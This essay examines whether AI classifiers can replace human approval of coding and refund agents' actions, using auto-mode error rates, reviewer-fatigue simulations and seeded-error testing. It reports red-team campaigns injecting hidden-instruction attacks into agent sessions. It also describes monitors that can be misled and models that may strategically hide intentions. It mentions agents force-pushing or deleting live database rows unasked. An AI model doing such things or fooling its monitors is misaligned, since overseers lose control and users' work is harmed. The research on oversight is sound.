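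The 17% is less certain than the 0.4% because it is based on only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic instead collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so some of the nine misses may be actions that a person had stopped. The classifier has also changed since March, and Anthropic has not published a newer result on the same test.

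### Seeing the danger but misreading the consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the user's request as permission for it. It made similar mistakes when a user had approved something comparable earlier in the session.

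Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more of what users had actually asked for, as happened when the classifier couldn't see their messages.

Under the current rules, whether a block is lifted depends partly on the user's wording. Anthropic says that "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user also has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. The permission normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says, and an organisation can add its own.

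A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for instance by writing "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployments, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message if it shortens the transcript in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

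### Comparing auto mode with manual approval

The comparison most favourable to auto mode took place in an artificial setting, where the classifier blocked 89% of planted commands and paid testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

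Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, Chad Kunsman of Gusto describes switching out of auto mode to work on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of them involve systems where one is possible.

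Looking only at flagged sessions also doesn't show how often serious harm occurs in each mode overall. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many it graded, so outsiders can't rule this out. The grading model may also have made mistakes.

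The difference could also understate auto mode's advantage if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions, because each session then had more chances to go wrong. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested, so it is less likely to result from the choice of cut-off. The result is encouraging, but an experiment that randomly assigned users to a mode would be much more persuasive.

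### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new one would miss about six of those and about two others, or roughly 8% in total. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks.

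Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the current figure may differ.

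Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review alone. They say it doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, and both people and automated tests had found ways to mislead it into approving commands. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate agent identities and monitoring.

### Does a better detector make the required review unnecessary?

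The case for replacing people can be put simply:

1. The model catches more dangerous actions than the people who now review them.
2. The purpose of the required review is to catch dangerous actions.
3. So the model may replace the required review.

The evidence gives the first premise some support, at least when the model is compared with people who click through prompts while doing other work. The second premise is only partly true. Many reviews exist to detect errors, but a required review can also authorize an action that is not permitted until someone entitled to decide has agreed to it.

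Even with a classifier that never missed an error, the camera that arrived on day 44 would still need a manager's decision. The receipts are real and the amount is correct, so there is no error to detect. The decision is whether to waive the retailer's deadline, and the manager can make it because the finance director gave her that power. Similarly, an auditor doesn't gain the right to approve payments by spotting more mistakes than the finance director.

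Auto mode checks authorisation only in the sense of whether the user asked for the action, and has no general way to determine whether the user was entitled to ask. Even a classifier that judges consent perfectly could let a developer raise the refund limit to $5,000 without the authority to do so. Auto mode is also weak at judging consent, which makes it a doubtful substitute for a person here, since authority depends on who agreed to what.

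The tests of auto mode measure how well it detects errors. They could give the finance director a good reason to let a model approve some refunds, but she still has to make that decision.

Anthropic's own products make this distinction. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from merging a code change that no human has approved, and from approving its own changes. But *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Approvals, which lets Claude approve routine changes if a team's written policy allows it. A similar model may be reviewing the code in both cases, but its approval counts only if the team has decided to delegate approval to it.

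### The case for letting the model approve

If a supervisor approves 40 refunds without opening them, nobody has checked for errors or really decided whether to pay each one, so the supervisor's authority is only nominal. If the company delegated the routine refunds to a model that does examine them, it would at least be honest about who is checking, and the supervisor would have more time for the difficult ones.

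Software companies already let AI models approve code changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that can approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It is an open-source version of a Meta system that accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. The maintainers are already responsible for the project, which makes the delegation easier to defend.

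Anthropic goes further with its own code. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, the company's main code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Nobody could read all of that line by line. On the Claude Code team, a classifier sorts each change by risk:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
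| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the risk level doesn't require it, and some parts of the code always need it.

Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. That is a good sign, but the total number of reversals may not have fallen. For example, if the number of changes doubled and the reversal rate fell by 40%, 50 reversals in 1,000 changes would become 60 in 2,000. The team also introduced several checks over this period and may have been using better models, so the improvement can't all be credited to approval by risk level. The reversal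 rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed.

A weak point in this delegation is the classifier that decides which changes a person will see. If it labels a dangerous change as low-risk, the two-person rule is never applied. Claude Approvals also takes its policy from a file in the team's repository, so changes to that file should need a person's approval too.

### The case for keeping a person

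In March, Anthropic said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and was arguably a step backwards for someone who does check every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It is similarly cautious about Claude Approvals. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes its warning that the tools may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and its advice that most customers first run Claude Approvals in a mode that only observes.

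This advice is somewhat at odds with the paid testers' poor results. It makes sense if the person reviews a few important actions with enough time and information, but much less sense if they also have to answer a hundred routine prompts.

Customers who like auto mode draw similar lines. Kunsman checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure because, as he told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code, he checks each review before it goes out in his name, though he may be no better than the classifier at finding mistakes in it.

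Human reviewers also provide some protection against repeated errors. A phrasing that fools the classifier could work in thousands of sessions until the vendor fixes the problem, whereas a team of reviewers will probably make more varied mistakes. The agent and the classifier often come from the same company, so they may miss the same problems. Neither company has published a direct test of this.

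An organisation can have a model comment on every change and still require a named person's approval. GitLab's *Unblock agentic software delivery with governed code review* (2026), which promotes GitLab's own AI reviewer, points out that comments on a change don't decide whether it can be merged. Similarly, Anthropic says that if an organisation requires a person's approval for a connected service, Claude Code never sends those requests to the classifier.

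At the retailer, a model could screen all 400 refunds for fraud and mismatched receipts, while the 40 large ones still wait for the supervisor. The finance director can later change the policy to let a model approve large refunds that have a scanned return and a matching receipt, and take responsibility for the result. Until she does, the model should report its findings to the supervisor as a list of what it checked and what it didn't, not as an approval.

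## How much a reviewer can check, and how to test the checking

Leaving the 40 large refunds with the supervisor helps only if the supervisor has time to check 40 a day and actually checks them. Sending the supervisor more requests as a precaution can, past some point, let more bad refunds through, because each harmless request leaves less attention for the bad ones.

### When more review lets more danger through

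Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled the actions by hand, chose many difficult cases and counted 83 as dangerous. Software gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, who gets tired. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

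r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Each further review then lowers the chance by two percentage points, so it is 60% after 45 reviews and stays at 20% from 65 onwards.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
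|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending 80 of the 125 actions for review lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, and sending all 125 lets 57% through. The extra reviews tire the reviewer so much that they cause more misses than they prevent.

No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse. The percentages are not estimates for a real team. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, and the reviewer never rested. A careful person might also have allowed some of the 83 dangerous actions, since 52 of them only needed approval.

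If the simulated reviewer always took the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk ones could never make the result worse, because they would come after the important decisions and even a tired reviewer would stop a fifth of the dangerous actions. The refund supervisor can start each day with the riskiest requests, but someone supervising a coding agent often can't review in that order, because the agent needs an answer before it can take its next step.

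Attackers could also tire a reviewer on purpose. Turan simulates one malicious action hidden behind a stream of harmless ones, again with a reviewer capacity of 25. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, but it succeeds roughly 80% of the time with about 250.

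### Rare errors are easy to miss

A fresh reviewer can also miss bad requests because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later experiments, untrained people sometimes missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images or fewer.

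When targets are rare, people become less willing to say they have found one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show this problem. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of the cases these professionals examine.

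In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of all requests were unsafe, and the best-informed volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. If only 2% of large refunds are bad, the supervisor may miss a larger share of them.

None of these visual-search experiments involved approving an agent's actions, and reading a refund request differs from finding a weapon in an X-ray. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

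*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Greying out the "approve" button for five seconds may therefore annoy the supervisor without improving the review. Automated triage is more promising. It also misses some bad requests, but it can reduce the number of requests the supervisor sees and raise the share that are bad.

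### When the refund queue triples

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers took about half a minute to judge a request from a prepared summary. Suppose the refund supervisor also opens the courier's receipt and the customer's history, which brings the total to three minutes per request. Forty requests a day then take two hours.

Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the arithmetic is hard to avoid. If a holiday sale triples the large refunds to 120 a day, and each needs three minutes, proper review takes six hours.

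A supervisor who still has only two hours could keep spending three minutes on each request. That would leave 80 unread every day, or 400 in a five-day week. If the gate refuses any request that nobody answers in time, customers with good claims will lose their refunds.

More likely, the supervisor speeds up to one minute each. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to estimate what haste costs. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

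1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose κ is two minutes and 2% of large refunds are bad.

| Daily average | 40 requests at three minutes | 120 requests at one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Chance of catching a bad request | 78% | 39% |
| Bad requests | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Caught | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Missed | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The supervisor missed about one bad refund per five-day week before the sale and now misses about seven. The number caught has also risen by half, so a manager who counts only refused refunds would think the supervisor had improved.

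Naito cites research on patent examiners that shows the same pressure in a real institution. When a promotion cut examiners' hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Limiting the load

One remedy is to set a maximum load before the queue grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a limit for each reviewer, risk tier and period of time. If the queue exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For example, the retailer could decide that two hours of one person's time covers 40 large refunds, or 12 overrides at ten minutes each.

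Pausing works well for a coding agent, which then stops producing changes for people to review. Pausing the refund agent keeps the supervisor's queue from growing, but customers still send back cameras and wait for their money. To clear 120 requests a day, the retailer needs two more people with as much time and authority as the supervisor, or a quicker way to do the same checks. Software that collects the receipt and the customer's history on one screen might save a minute per request. The finance director could also shorten the queue by raising the $500 threshold.

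The choice of agent also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 400 requests, that would be 157 reviews instead of 118.

A daily limit doesn't prevent fatigue within a long session. Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and sharing high-stakes reviews among several people. The retailer could split the two hours into four sessions. To find out whether 40 is the right limit, the retailer has to measure how many bad requests the supervisor catches at that pace.

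### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known-bad item that someone places in a review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The system blocks it from taking effect even if they approve it.

At the retailer, the fraud team could write a test request to refund $680 for a camera whose serial number doesn't match the order. It appears in the queue like any other request. A hidden record on the server marks it as a test, so the gate pays no money and sends no email if the supervisor approves it. After the supervisor decides, the screen shows that the request was a test and that the serial number didn't match.

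If the supervisor catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so a colleague who catches 16 of 20 may be no better. If the supervisor caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, but at one test a day that would take 40 working weeks. Combining results from several supervisors gives a faster estimate for the review process, but not for each person.

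Even if a supervisor catches all 20 seeded errors, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true catch rate is above about 86%. To show at the same confidence level that a supervisor misses fewer than 5% of seeded errors, the retailer would need 59 catches in a row. Lijo applies the same statistics to audits of AI-written drafts, where showing that the error rate is below q takes roughly 3/q audits without an error.

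The catch rate lets the retailer estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the supervisor refuses five bad refunds in ten days. At a catch rate of 60%, there were probably about eight bad refunds in total, so the company paid about three. At 36% there would have been about 14, and at 81% about six, so the number paid could plausibly be from one to nine. The estimate is valid only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

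To find out why reviewers miss errors, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having someone assess past cases with plenty of time, then measuring how many of the known errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. Giving the same reviewers some cases without time pressure would help show whether workload is the cause. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors when unhurried but 60% on a normal day needs a lighter load, while one who catches 60% either way probably needs better information or training.

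The tests should include good requests as well, because a supervisor who refuses everything would catch every seeded error.

### What airport screening shows

Airports have used seeded errors for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, a message immediately appears saying that it was a test. Many countries require such a system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

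Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of the projected images, and they caught 88% at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat a good score on test images as a measure of how many real weapons screeners catch.

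Seeded errors may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the Ts in these trials when the session also included 50 extra trials with feedback, whether in one block or scattered throughout. False alarms remained rare. A further experiment suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

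However, when students searched for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the test trials. If the retailer seeds only mismatched serial numbers, its supervisor may get better at checking serial numbers but not at spotting forged receipts.

A second reader may work as well as seeded errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. But having a second person read every large refund would double the reviewing time, while one seeded error a day takes three minutes.

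### Reading the approval log

Measuring review precisely with seeded errors takes months, but an approval log can show warning signs sooner, though each sign can have an innocent explanation. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks examine how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what an agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues add another sign, whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise.

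| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Complicated requests take no longer than simple ones | The screen already highlights what matters |
| Rejection rate | Almost no refusals in hundreds of requests | Almost all the requests are good |
| Edit rate | The supervisor never corrects an amount | The agent calculates amounts correctly |
| Requests for evidence | The supervisor stops asking, even for large refunds | The agent now attaches every document |

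As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate is ambiguous unless the company has a separate estimate of how many requests are bad. If 2% of large refund requests are bad, a day without refusals proves little, because nearly half of all days have no bad requests. But at that rate, a supervisor who catches 60% of bad requests would have less than a 1% chance of approving 400 requests in a row, so a log of 400 straight approvals would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the review.

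A second person can estimate that 2% by reviewing a random sample of requests without seeing the first decision. This also finds real mistakes, but slowly. If 2% of requests are bad and the first reviewer catches 60% of them, about 0.8% of approved refunds are bad. Even a second reviewer who never missed anything would have only about a 55% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. The mistakes this review finds are especially useful because the fraud team can turn them into new, realistic seeded errors.

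### When an agent is more autonomous than its settings say

Hsu and colleagues argue that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than it was configured to be. They propose five tiers of autonomy, from T0, where an agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard.

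Under this scheme, a setting that requires approval isn't enough for T2. The log must also show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3. For example, if the supervisor approved each large refund within four seconds, the refund agent would count as T3 for those refunds, even though it was set up as T2.

Even the T3 label may be too generous. An agent at T3 can rely on a person when it asks for help, but a supervisor who approves everything would probably approve those requests too. The agent would then be acting alone, as at T4, but without the protections T4 requires: software that blocks actions outside the agent's limits, and a tested way for the system to stop safely. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-built T4 system can be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable.

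Empty approvals are therefore a form of authority creep. The retailer has to either restore the review or ask the finance director to let the agent pay large refunds alone, with suitable caps.

The proposal is a working draft, and the distinction between real and reflexive approval still needs testing. Hsu and colleagues leave open which log patterns show careful review. Four seconds, for example, may be plenty for a duplicate request but far too little for a disputed one. They also leave open whether reviewers' performance on seeded errors predicts how they handle unusual real cases.

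### Reviewers who spot the tests

Seeded errors lose their value if reviewers can tell they were planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to look for such flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon.

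Supervisors could recognize refund tests too, if the tests always arrived at 9 a.m. or came from customers with no order history. The fraud team can avoid this by adapting real bad requests and varying when they appear. It can also compare how often supervisors catch old and new test designs. If they catch 90% of a familiar kind and 50% of a new kind, they have probably learned to recognize the familiar one. Supervisors should know that tests happen, but not when.

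### Gaming the numbers

Other measures are easier to game. If the retailer requires three minutes per request, a supervisor can open one and answer email until the time is up. A target for refusals would encourage the supervisor to turn down good claims, and a target for edits would encourage trivial changes, such as moving commas. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people.

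These risks are a good reason to use the results to fix working conditions first. If the supervisor misses three seeded errors in an afternoon, the system could pause the queue and suggest a break. If every supervisor misses forged receipts, the screen probably doesn't show receipts clearly enough. Disciplining one person would fix neither problem and would give the others a reason to try to spot which items are tests.

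Seeded errors also don't suit rare decisions. At one test a month, a manager who signs three overrides a week would need 20 months to complete 20 tests, and the confidence interval would still be wide. The retailer would do better to have a second manager independently review the evidence for each override before any money moves.
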